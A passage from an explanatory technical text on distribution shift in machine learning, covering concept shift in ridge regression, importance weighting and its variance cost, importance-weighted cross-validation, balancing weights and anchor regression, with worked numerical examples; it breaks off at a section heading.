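These results all assume that the relation between inputs and label stays the same. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a study of random-feature models in financial forecasting, argues that changes in this relation deserve at least as much attention. It cites work suggesting that such changes may be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders.

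Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, study ridge regression when the inputs keep their distribution but the true coefficients change from $\beta$ to $\beta_T$. They always set the penalty to its ID-optimal value, so double descent can't explain any of their results.

In one version, some features are robust and keep their coefficients, while the others have no effect on the label at test time. Suppose all features have the same variance, and let $q$ be the robust features' share of the squared coefficients. A model with no data predicts zero and misses the robust part, so its error is $q$ as a share of the original signal. A model with unlimited data gets the robust part right but also relies on the other features, so its error is $1-q$. If 80 per cent of the signal is robust, going from no data to unlimited data lowers the OOD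 error from 0.8 to 0.2, but if only 30 per cent is robust, it raises the error from 0.3 to 0.7.

For general changes, let $\kappa=\lVert\beta_T\rVert/\lVert\beta\rVert$ be the ratio of the coefficient vectors' lengths and $\theta$ the angle between them. Write $g$ for the share of the original signal that the model has learned, so that its ID excess error is $1-g$. With equal feature variances and the ID-optimal penalty, the OOD excess error simplifies to

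$$\frac{E_{\text{OOD}}}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}=\kappa^2+g\,(1-2\kappa\cos\theta).$$

More data raise $g$ from 0 toward 1. Whether this lowers OOD error depends on the sign of the bracket, which changes at $\kappa\cos\theta=1/2$, the boundary between weak and strong shift. If the coefficients halve, or keep their length and rotate by 60 degrees, they are at this boundary and OOD error is the same for any amount of data. Noise affects how quickly $g$ rises but doesn't move the boundary.

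OOD error is again a linear function of ID error across models trained on different amounts of data, with a slope of $2\kappa\cos\theta-1$. Under a strong shift the slope is negative, so target error rises as error on held-out source data falls. This depends on tuning the penalty to the source. Patil and colleagues proved that more data cannot raise target error if the penalty is always the best one for the target.

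*Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) shows that deleting a random example from a ridge model's training set lowers its test loss on average, under certain conditions on the training data and for a range of penalties. For large training sets, deletion helps in this way only if there is a distribution shift. But shifted data can also be useful, and *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) describes cases where ridge error falls faster with a mixture of two datasets than with either one alone.

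### Why error can fall and then rise

If all features have the same variance, OOD error either falls or rises steadily with more data. It can change direction when the variances differ, because a model needs more data to learn the effects of features that vary little. Nguyen and colleagues divide the signal equally between high-variance features and features with a tenth of that variance. The table shows the OOD error in an idealised case where the model learns all the high-variance features first and one of the two groups no longer affects the label at test time.

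| Features that lose their effect | No data | High-variance features learned | All features learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High-variance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the low-variance features lose their effect, error first falls as the model learns the high-variance features, then rises as it learns the low-variance ones. When the high-variance features lose their effect instead, error rises before it falls, and a small amount of data can be worse than none. In practice the two stages of learning overlap, so the actual curves are less extreme.

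Principal component regression would avoid the late rise in error by leaving out the low-variance features. But it keeps the high-variance features, which is the wrong choice if those are the ones that change.

### Experiments with transformers and images

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on about a million linear rules with 32 inputs. Each prompt contained examples of one rule followed by a new input, and the network had to predict the new input's label. At test time, the correct label followed a different rule from the examples. The network's weights stayed fixed, so adding data meant adding examples to the prompt.

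The errors closely matched the ridge formula. More examples in the prompt lowered the error when the two rules were similar and raised it when they differed strongly.

The error also depended on the network's training data. When tested on inputs with unequal variances, after the coefficients of the high-variance features had been shrunk, a network trained on equal-variance inputs had an even more pronounced rise and fall in error than the theory predicted. A network trained on inputs with unequal variances behaved as if it had first rescaled all features to the same variance, which removes the initial rise. These transformers learned only linear regression, so the results show that a long context can increase error, but not how often this happens when people give language models outdated examples.

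In the image experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, using 10,000 to 60,000 training images. They split the test images into principal components and shuffled the low-variance components among images, so that the shuffled components no longer carried information about the label. When few components were left intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate on both datasets. This supports the prediction for strong shifts, but the shuffling also creates combinations of components that may never occur in real images, so the inputs changed as well as their relation to the label.

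### Larger models after a conditional shift

Extra parameters can also make a model rely more on a relation that no longer holds. Hao and colleagues cite several analyses in which larger models rely more easily on unstable features. This seems to contradict their finding that size helps, but the model behind that finding assumes a stable relation.

The formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues show how model size matters when the relation between inputs and labels changes, because they give the average fitted coefficients and the variance, neither of which depends on the test labels. In a variation of the earlier example, the input distribution stays the same and every true coefficient falls to a fifth of its training value.

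| Features per example | Squared bias | Variance | OOD excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.727 |
| Unlimited | 0.369 | 0.055 | 0.424 |

The smallest model underestimates the old coefficients so badly that it has little bias under the new ones, but its predictions vary widely from one training run to the next. The largest model has learned the old relation well, and bias makes up 87 per cent of its error. Its total error is still slightly lower than the smallest model's, though a model that always predicted zero would have an error of only 0.04. Larger models and more data bring predictions closer to the right answer when the relation is stable, but after a change this large they mostly make the wrong predictions more consistent across training runs.

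## Reweighting training data to match the test inputs

The training set usually contains some of the examples that are common in the target, but in smaller proportion. If only the inputs have changed, a modeller can give these examples more weight so that the training data resemble the target. This removes bias but raises variance, because the fit then depends on fewer examples.

### Importance weights

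The importance weight of an input is its density in the target divided by its density in the source:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

When the estate agency moved from the city to the suburb, houses rose from 5 to 80 per cent of its sales, so a house sold in the city gets a weight of 16 and a flat sold there gets 0.21.

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a model's loss on one example, such as its squared error. Under covariate shift, both distributions have the same $p(y\mid x)$, so

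$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big]&=\iint \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_S(x)\,dy\,dx\\
&=\iint \ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dy\,dx=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(x,y)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The average weighted loss on source examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of target error. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that this holds for any fixed model, meaning one that does not depend on the examples used to score it. In the agency's case, weighting the city sales gives excess errors of 32.2 for model A and 4.6 for model B, the same as in the suburb. With these estimates, the agency would have chosen B. The same weights can also be used to fit a model by minimising the weighted error.

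The proof divides by $p_S(x)$, so every input that can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the source, a condition that *Stratified Learning* (2021) states explicitly. Applications do not always meet this condition. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that imitate industrial simulations such as the hot rolling of metal. Its source and target cover separate ranges of the design parameters, so the true weight of every training example is zero. The paper still uses importance weighting to select models, but the identity gives no guarantee in this case.

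In practice the weights are unknown and have to be estimated from data, but the target inputs don't need labels. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.8 of coming from the target, that input's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. Other methods estimate the ratio of densities directly.

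Estimated weights can work better than the true ones. If a sample of 1,000 city sales happens to include 60 houses instead of the expected 50, the true weights give houses too much influence, while weights based on the sample correct for the extra houses. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows this effect for methods that calibrate the width of prediction intervals. Weights estimated from the calibration inputs and a target sample four times as large gave lower variance than the true weights, but weights estimated from a separate source sample always gave higher variance.

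### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the model is a straight line. The training inputs follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs follow $N(d,1)$. This is pure covariate shift, but no straight line fits the curve everywhere.

On the source, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, so the best line has a slope of zero. It is the constant 1, the average of $x^2$, and its error is the variance of $x^2$, which is 2. At test, write $x=d+z$, where $z$ follows $N(0,1)$. The constant's error is then

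$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(d^2+2dz+z^2-1)^2\big]=d^4+4d^2+2.$$

For $d=2$ this is 34. The best line for the test inputs is $2dx+1-d^2$, or $4x-3$ when $d=2$. It misses the curve by $z^2-1$, so its error is again 2. The model class can fit the target as well as the source, but the best line is different for each. More unweighted training data would only bring the fit closer to the constant 1.

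Here the importance weight is

$$w(x)=e^{dx-d^2/2}.$$

With unlimited data, weighted least squares finds the best target line and cuts the error from 34 to 2.

### What the weights cost

For $d=2$, an example at $x=0$ gets a weight of 0.14 and one at $x=3$ gets a weight of 55. A few examples from the right-hand tail of the source therefore dominate the fit. The effective sample size measures how far the weights concentrate. *FOSSIL* (2025) gives the standard formula,

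$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. In large samples, the effective share $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. In the example this is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-d^2},$$

or 37 per cent for $d=1$ and 1.8 per cent for $d=2$. A thousand training examples are then worth about 18. For the estate agency the share is 7.8 per cent, so 1,000 city sales are worth 78.

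Small shifts in many inputs can have the same effect as a large shift in one. If the inputs are independent, the exponent is the sum of their squared shifts, so moving a hundred inputs by a fifth of a standard deviation each also leaves 1.8 per cent. Many of these inputs may not influence the label, and correcting for shifts in those that don't adds variance without reducing bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses an example model in which each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the leading error term by $1+\tau^2/3$, where $\tau$ is the size of its shift. Ten such inputs with $\tau=0.5$ more than double the error. The paper proposes learning which features matter for prediction and weighting only for changes in those.

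The average squared weight can also be infinite. If the source is $N(0,1)$ and the target has the same mean but a variance of 2 or more, the weights grow so fast in the tails that $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ diverges. The usual error bounds for weighted learning require this average to be finite, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) observes that in practice it often isn't.

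Even when it is finite, the effective sample size can understate how much precision is lost by weighting. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) relates the variance of the average weight to a distance between the two distributions, but does not claim that the effective sample size alone determines the error. In the straight-line example with $d=1$, a line fitted to $n$ target examples has an error of about $2+12/n$, while a line fitted to $n$ weighted source examples has an error of about $2+177/n$. Weighted fitting therefore needs about 15 times as many examples to match the precision of the target data, although an effective share of 37 per cent suggests fewer than three times as many. The difference arises because the largest weights fall on inputs far to the right, where the line fits worst.

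### Why a correct model needs no weights

If the model class contains the true relation, weighting has no bias to remove. The correct function has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives this argument for models fitted by maximum likelihood. With enough data, the weighted and unweighted fits therefore approach the same function, but the unweighted fit has less variance.

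Suppose the true relation in the example had been a straight line with noise variance $\sigma^2$. In large samples, the excess error on the target would be

$$\frac{\sigma^2(2+d^2)}{n}\ \text{without weights},\qquad e^{d^2}\,\frac{\sigma^2(2+d^2)}{n}\ \text{with them}.$$

For $d=2$, weighting makes the error 55 times as large. Here the effective sample size describes the cost exactly.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, established that for large samples, density-ratio weights are best when the model is wrong and equal weights are best when it is correct. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, proved that equal weights are best for a correct linear regression model at any sample size, provided the noise has the same variance everywhere.

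Weights also lose their effect on a model flexible enough to fit every training label exactly, because its error on each training example is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any positive weight. Weighted fitting therefore mainly helps models that are too simple for the source data, though weights remain useful for scoring models of any size.

### Partial and truncated weights

For moderate samples, Shimodaira recommends partial weights, which raise each importance weight to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary least squares, and $\gamma=1$ gives full importance weighting. In the straight-line example, multiplying the source density by $w(x)^\gamma$ gives a density proportional to $N(\gamma d,1)$, so partial weights move the training inputs only part of the way to the target. The remaining distance, $(1-\gamma)d$, replaces $d$ in the error formula, and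 the effective share becomes $e^{-\gamma^2d^2}$. The table gives the results for $d=2$.

| Power $\gamma$ | Fitted line | Target error with unlimited data | Effective share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1$ | 34 | 100% |
| 0.25 | $x+0.75$ | 16.1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | $2x$ | 7 | 37% |
| 0.75 | $3x-1.25$ | 3.1 | 11% |
| 1 | $4x-3$ | 2 | 1.8% |

Raising the weights to the power 1/2 removes 27 of the 32 units of avoidable error and leaves an effective sample size of 37 per cent of the original. Using the full weights removes the other 5 units but reduces the effective sample size to about 2 per cent of the original. Full weights are best with unlimited data, but with a few hundred examples a power below 1 is likely to do better.

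Another option is to truncate the weights, replacing any weight above a cap $c$ by $c$. The weighted source then no longer represents a share of the target equal to the average weight cut off, $\mathbb{E}_S[\max(w-c,0)]$. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that this share is at most $N^{-3}$ for a cap that grows only as the square root of $\log N$, where $N$ is a sample size. The proof requires very large weights to be extremely rare, and they are not rare enough when the mean of a normal distribution shifts. With $d=2$ and a cap of 10, the effective share rises from 1.8 to 15 per cent, but the truncated weights leave out 28 per cent of the target.

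### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Choosing the power or the cap is itself a model selection problem, and ordinary cross-validation would solve it for the wrong distribution. Shimodaira adapted an information criterion for the purpose. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed a more general method, which weights the held-out losses instead:

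$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(y_i,\hat f_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the model fitted without example $i$. Since example $i$ played no part in fitting $\hat f_{-i}$, the two-line proof applies to each term. The expected value of $\hat R$ is therefore exactly the target error of a model trained on $n-1$ source examples. This holds for any loss, model and fitting method, provided that the weights are correct.

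In one experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. By the formula above, the effective sample size was only about 10. They then chose the power $\gamma$ from eleven values between 0 and 1. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the test error was 0.077 with importance-weighted cross-validation, 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, and 0.069 with the best $\gamma$ in each repetition. Noise accounts for about 0.06 of each figure.

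The gains were smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people to train classifiers to tell which of two movements a person intended. They trained on one session and tested on a later one, when the signals had drifted, and estimated the weights from unlabeled recordings made early in the later session. Choosing $\gamma$ by importance-weighted cross-validation gave fewer errors than an unweighted classifier in five sets, more in one and the same number in eight. The largest improvement cut the error rate from 22.5 to 17.5 per cent. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, it gave fewer errors in three sets and more in none. The gains may have been small partly because weighting could not help much on these data, since even the best possible $\gamma$ beat the unweighted classifier in only eight sets.

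Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score can still lead to the wrong choice of model if its variance is high. The estate agency's weighted score depends mostly on the 50 or so houses in every 1,000 sales, so one unusual house can change which of two similar models scores better.

Zhang and colleagues fit the model at many powers and average the results. They decide how much each fit counts using a criterion that estimates target error from source labels and unlabeled target inputs. If the model is wrong, the average's excess error approaches that of the best possible combination as the samples grow. If the model is correct and a penalty in the criterion grows with the sample, the average concentrates on fits with little or no weighting. The proofs assume that the importance weights have an upper limit, which excludes the straight-line example.

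### Tuning balancing weights to the target

Economists and medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment. To find out how a job-training course affected earnings, they need to know what its participants would have earned without it. They have to estimate this from controls (the source), who did not take the course and may differ from the participants (the target) in age, education and past earnings.

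Balancing methods choose weights $g_i$ for the controls, adding up to 1, that make the controls' average characteristics match the participants'. The weighted average of the controls' earnings then estimates the missing quantity. Because exact balance may require putting nearly all the weight on a few people, *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines imperfect weights with a ridge regression fitted to the controls. The regression corrects the estimate for the remaining imbalance. This amounts to changing the weights, and the ridge penalty $\lambda$ determines by how much. A small penalty improves the balance and usually concentrates the weights, while a very large one leaves the original weights almost unchanged.

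Let $\nu$ be the target's average input, $p$ the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. If the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction and their squares sum to $r^2$ on average, the expected squared error for the target mean is exactly

$$R(\lambda)=\underbrace{\frac{r^2}{p}\Big\lVert\sum_i g_i(\lambda)\,x_i-\nu\Big\rVert^2}_{\text{remaining imbalance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2\sum_i g_i(\lambda)^2}_{\text{noise from the weights}}.$$

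The first term is squared bias, averaged over the possible coefficients. The second is variance, which equals $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ because the weights add up to 1. Yang, Lei and colleagues estimate $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$ from the controls, compute $R(\lambda)$ for a range of penalties and choose the penalty that minimizes it. When the original weights depend on target inputs, they evaluate the penalties on separate target inputs.

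As with ridge regression, the penalty that predicts best on the source may not be best for the target. In simulations with 50 inputs and either 40 or 100 controls, ordinary cross-validation on the source chose much smaller penalties than the target-aware rule and gave larger errors. The target-aware rule had the lowest average excess error in 39 of 48 settings, and a variant that estimates $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$ differently had the lowest in the other nine.

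Yang, Lei and colleagues also applied the method to data on 185 participants in a US job-training programme and 727 controls from a household survey, with 171 inputs. They measured the error directly against the known earnings of a group from the original randomised trial who had not received the training. On these data, the method did worse than one kind of balancing weights alone. When they made the shift about 4 times as large, adding the tuned regression to those weights lowered the root-mean-square error by 28 per cent, and when they made it about 16 times as large, by 37 per cent. Another kind of weights achieved close balance but had an effective sample size of only 15 of the 727 controls. For these weights, the target-aware rule set a large penalty and hardly changed them.

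Reweighting can correct only some shifts when there are more inputs than examples. The paper's second application reweighted 48 control profiles of gene activity, each with 500 inputs, to represent cells with altered genes. The 48 profiles differ in at most 47 independent directions, so weights cannot remove a shift in the remaining directions. Standard balancing methods reduced the imbalance by at most about 4 per cent, even though they put most of the weight on the equivalent of 4 to 13 profiles.

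### Why input weights do not correct a conditional shift

All these methods assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In the job-training case, participants without the course must earn the same on average as controls with the same characteristics. An importance weight depends only on $x$, so it changes how often each input counts but not the labels that go with it. For squared error, the weighted source error of a fixed model is

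$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[(f_S(x)-\hat f(x))^2+\sigma_S^2(x)\big].$$

Reweighting matches the training inputs to the target distribution, but the labels still follow the source function $f_S$. Under a pure label mean shift, every weight is 1, so reweighting has no effect.

When both the input distribution and the relation between inputs and outputs change, weighting corrects only for the change in inputs and can increase the total error. In the straight-line example with $d=2$, suppose the true relation at test is $x^2+3$. The weighted line $4x-3$ has an error of 11, but the importance-weighted cross-validation estimate is still 2. If the relation instead flattens to $y=1$ at test, the unweighted model is exactly right, and weighting raises the error from 0 to 32.

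Weights based on labels can correct some conditional shifts. Sugiyama and colleagues note that if class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, weighting each example by the change in its class's frequency makes cross-validation almost unbiased again. This requires knowing that the shift is of this kind, which is impossible to determine from unlabeled data in some cases, such as Garg and colleagues' example of two overlapping classes.

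## Accepting higher in-distribution error to limit worst-case error

Importance weights require a sample of target inputs and a stable relation between inputs and labels, but a model often has to be deployed without either. If the training data come from several places or periods, the differences among them show how the data tend to shift. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) uses these differences to limit the error after similar shifts, including larger ones than any in the training data, but this raises the ID error.

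### The anchor variable and the objective

An anchor variable $A$ records where the differences come from, such as the hospital that treated a patient or the day someone hired a bicycle. The inputs, the label and any hidden variables must not influence the anchor. The model needs it only during training.

For a linear model with coefficients $b$ and variables centred at zero, anchor regression splits the residual $Y-X^\top b$ into the part that $A$ predicts, written $P_A(Y-X^\top b)$, and the rest. It then minimises

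$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is a label such as the name of a hospital, the part that $A$ predicts is the hospital's mean residual. Let $w_e$ be the share of the data from environment $e$, and let $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ be the mean and variance of the residuals there. The objective is then

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e^2.$$

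At $\gamma=1$ the two sums add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on systematic errors, such as predictions that are too high in one hospital and too low in another. Fitting the model only requires multiplying each environment's mean inputs and mean label by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaving the deviations from those means unchanged, and running least squares on the result.

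As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the fit relies only on differences between environments. This limit is instrumental-variable regression, which economists use to estimate a causal effect when a hidden factor influences both the input and the label. Interpreting the estimate as causal requires that the anchor affect the label only through the inputs. Anchor regression does not need this assumption to protect against shifts.

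### An example with a hidden factor

Suppose that a home's floor area $X$ depends on the local building rules $A$ and on the owner's wealth $H$, which the data do not record. Wealthy owners also pay for better fittings, which raise the price $Y$. In standardised units,

$$X=A+H,\qquad Y=X+H,$$

where $A$ and $H$ are independent, with mean zero and a variance of 1. An extra unit of floor area adds 1 to the price, but larger homes also tend to have better fittings. A model with slope $b$ has the residual

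$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(2-b)H,$$

so its training error is $(1-b)^2+(2-b)^2$. Least squares chooses a slope of 1.5, with an error of 0.50. It does better than the causal slope of 1 because it partly treats floor area as a sign of good fittings.

Now let the rules change, so that a shift $v$ with a mean square of 10 replaces $A$. The error becomes

$$(b-1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]+(2-b)^2,$$

which is 2.75 for least squares. The shift enters squared, as it did in the calculation for a label mean shift, but here the square of the slope's departure from 1 multiplies it. If $v$ is a constant, for example, the average price moves by $v$ and the average prediction by $bv$, which leaves a gap of $(1-b)v$.

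The part of the residual that $A$ predicts is $(1-b)A$. With $\gamma=10$, anchor regression therefore minimises $10(1-b)^2+(2-b)^2$, which equals the error after the shift. The best slope is $1+1/(1+\gamma)$, or 1.09.

| Model | Slope | Training error | Error, mean square 10 | Error, mean square 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=10$ | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
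| Causal slope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are for unlimited data, so the models' errors differ only in squared bias. In distribution, anchor regression's squared bias is 0.33 higher than that of least squares, but after the shift of mean square 10 it is 1.84 lower.

With limited data, anchor regression also has a higher variance than least squares. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives a formula for this variance in a version of the example with extra noise of variance 1 in both $X$ and $Y$. With $n$ training cases, the variance of the fitted slope is about $0.56/n$ for least squares, $1.24/n$ at $\gamma=10$ and $2/n$ in the instrumental-variable limit. Unlike ridge regression, anchor regression increases both bias and variance ID, and its only benefit is lower bias after the shift.

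Anchor regression and ridge regression can also move a coefficient in opposite directions. If the hidden factor lowered the price, so that $Y=X-H$, the least-squares slope would be 0.5. Anchor regression with $\gamma=10$ would raise it to 0.91, while a ridge penalty would shrink it toward zero.

The sign of $v$ makes no difference in the example, yet the robust model does better after a large shift. Random label mean shifts did not change the ranking of models, but here the training data contain smaller shifts of the same kind, which show that floor area and price move together one for one.

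### Why the penalised error is a worst case

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove their main theorem for systems in which the inputs, the label and the hidden variables are linear functions of one another, of random noise $\varepsilon$ and of a shift $MA$. The matrix $M$ holds the effect of the anchor on each variable. Solving the linear equations turns the residual into $u_b^\top(\varepsilon+MA)$ for some vector $u_b$ that depends on the model's coefficients. If a new shift $v$, independent of the noise, replaces $MA$, the cross term vanishes and the expected squared error is

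$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(u_b^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(u_b^\top v)^2\big].$$

Let $C^\gamma$ be the set of shifts whose mean square in every direction is at most $\gamma$ times that of the training shifts. Within this set, the last term is at most $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(u_b^\top MA)^2]$, and some shift reaches that limit. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

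The left side involves only the training distribution, while the right side is the worst error over shifts that may never have occurred. Since the two are equal for every $b$, the same model minimises both. At $\gamma=1$, the theorem implies that least squares is the best choice against shifts no larger than those in training.

The theorem also covers anchors that act on the label or on hidden variables, where the causal slope can be a poor choice. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, explains that causal coefficients are optimal against arbitrarily strong shifts that neither act directly on the label nor change how the inputs determine it. Suppose the anchor $A$ changes the owners' wealth $H$, so that $H=A+U$, $X=H+V$ and $Y=X+H$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent noise with variance 1. After a shift of mean square 10, the causal slope of 1 has an error of 11. Least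 squares has a slope of 1.67 and an error of 1.67, while anchor regression with $\gamma=10$ has a slope of 1.92 and an error of 0.92.

A noisy record of the anchor weakens the protection. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) shows that if $\rho$ is the share of the record's variance that reflects the true anchor, a nominal strength of $\gamma$ protects only up to $1+(\gamma-1)\rho$ times the anchor's training mean square. If half of the variance is noise, $\gamma=10$ protects only up to 5.5 times that mean square. In general, $\rho$ cannot be determined from the training data, but the paper also proves that two separate noisy records of the same anchor are enough to restore the original guarantee.

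### The price when no shift comes

In the housing example, the first increases in $\gamma$ are cheap and the later ones expensive.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Training error | Error, mean square 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.06 to the training error and removes 1.19 from the error after the shift. The training error is almost flat near the least-squares slope, so a small move away from that slope adds little to it. Going from 4 to 10 adds 0.15 to the training error and removes only 0.13 from the error after the shift.

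The model with $\gamma=10$ is better than least squares only if the shift's mean square is above 2.4. The causal slope is fully invariant to the shift, but it is better than both only when the shift is very large, with a mean square above 21.

A shift that may not happen justifies less protection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the mean square will rise to 10, and otherwise nothing will change. The average error is 0.73 for least squares and 0.84 for $\gamma=10$. The lowest average, 0.66, comes from $\gamma=1.9$, the average mean square over the two possibilities. The model with $\gamma=10$ has a lower average error than least squares only if the chance of the shift is above about 15 per cent. Below that, choosing it makes sense only for someone who cares more about the worst case than the average.

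### Choosing the strength on real data

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the variables and the anchor are jointly normal, a $\gamma$ of 2.7 minimises the 90th percentile of the error across values of the anchor, and a $\gamma$ of 3.8 minimises the 95th. For other data, they recommend cross-validation that holds out whole environments and compares models by the chosen percentile. This works if future environments differ in much the same way as past ones.

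They tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using the weather to predict demand and the date as the anchor. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, training on four and testing on the fifth. A $\gamma$ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10 per cent below least squares. On the days easiest to predict, a larger $\gamma$ made the errors slightly worse. The 10 per cent improvement is probably optimistic, because they used the same held-out blocks to choose $\gamma$ and to measure the improvement.

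The gains were smaller in a much larger test. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead in a database that the model had not seen. With the database as the anchor, linear anchor regression lowered the squared error by 1 to 3 per cent on three of the target databases. A version built on decision trees, which the theorem does not cover, lowered it by about 1 per cent on four target databases and about 3 per cent on data from a Chinese children's hospital.

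To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. For several targets, anchor regression roughly doubled that number, so a gain of 1 per cent can be equivalent to having much more local data. At the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the model trained on all the other data, so a few target labels helped more there than any choice of $\gamma$.

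These gains are the best over a range of strengths, and the right strength was hard to find. When Londschien and colleagues held out one training database at a time, cross-validation typically chose a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. They considered this reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most dissimilar ones, which differed more from the training databases than those databases did from one another. Knowing the size of the shift in advance was not enough to choose $\gamma$ either, because in the linear models, making the ordinary regularisation ten times as strong reduced the best $\gamma$ to about a tenth.

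Small environments also limit the protection, because part of each mean residual is noise. Londschien's analysis implies that with ten cases in each environment, the effective $\gamma$ cannot exceed about 10, however large the nominal value.

### Shifts in new directions

Increasing $\gamma$ protects against larger shifts only in directions that appear in the training data. If building rules vary between the training neighbourhoods but interest rates do not, the data show how prices respond to the rules but not how they respond to interest rates.

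Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the best possible protection in this case. Suppose that one input never shifts in training. Its causal coefficient is unknown, but its size is at most $C$. If the model gives the input a coefficient of $\beta$, a shift of mean square $\gamma'$ in that input can add as much as

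$$\gamma'\,(C+|\beta|)^2$$

to the error. With $C=1$ and $\gamma'=10$, the worst case is 22.5 for $\beta=0.5$ and 10 for $\beta=0$. Even the best model's worst-case error therefore keeps growing in proportion to the mean square of the new shift. Along the training directions, by contrast, it levels off.

When new shifts are large, the optimal model gives no weight to the directions in which they occur, so it loses whatever those directions contributed to in-distribution accuracy. It keeps part of that contribution when the shifts are small. This advice is cautious because it guards against the worst case, in which the causal coefficient has the opposite sign to the model's.

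Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene-activity data from single cells, predicting each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene suppressed, anchor regression was among the best methods. But when some had a different gene suppressed, it did worse than least squares, which has no protection against shift. The model that allowed for shifts in new directions did better than both, by a margin that grew with the share of such cells.

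### Rare shifts

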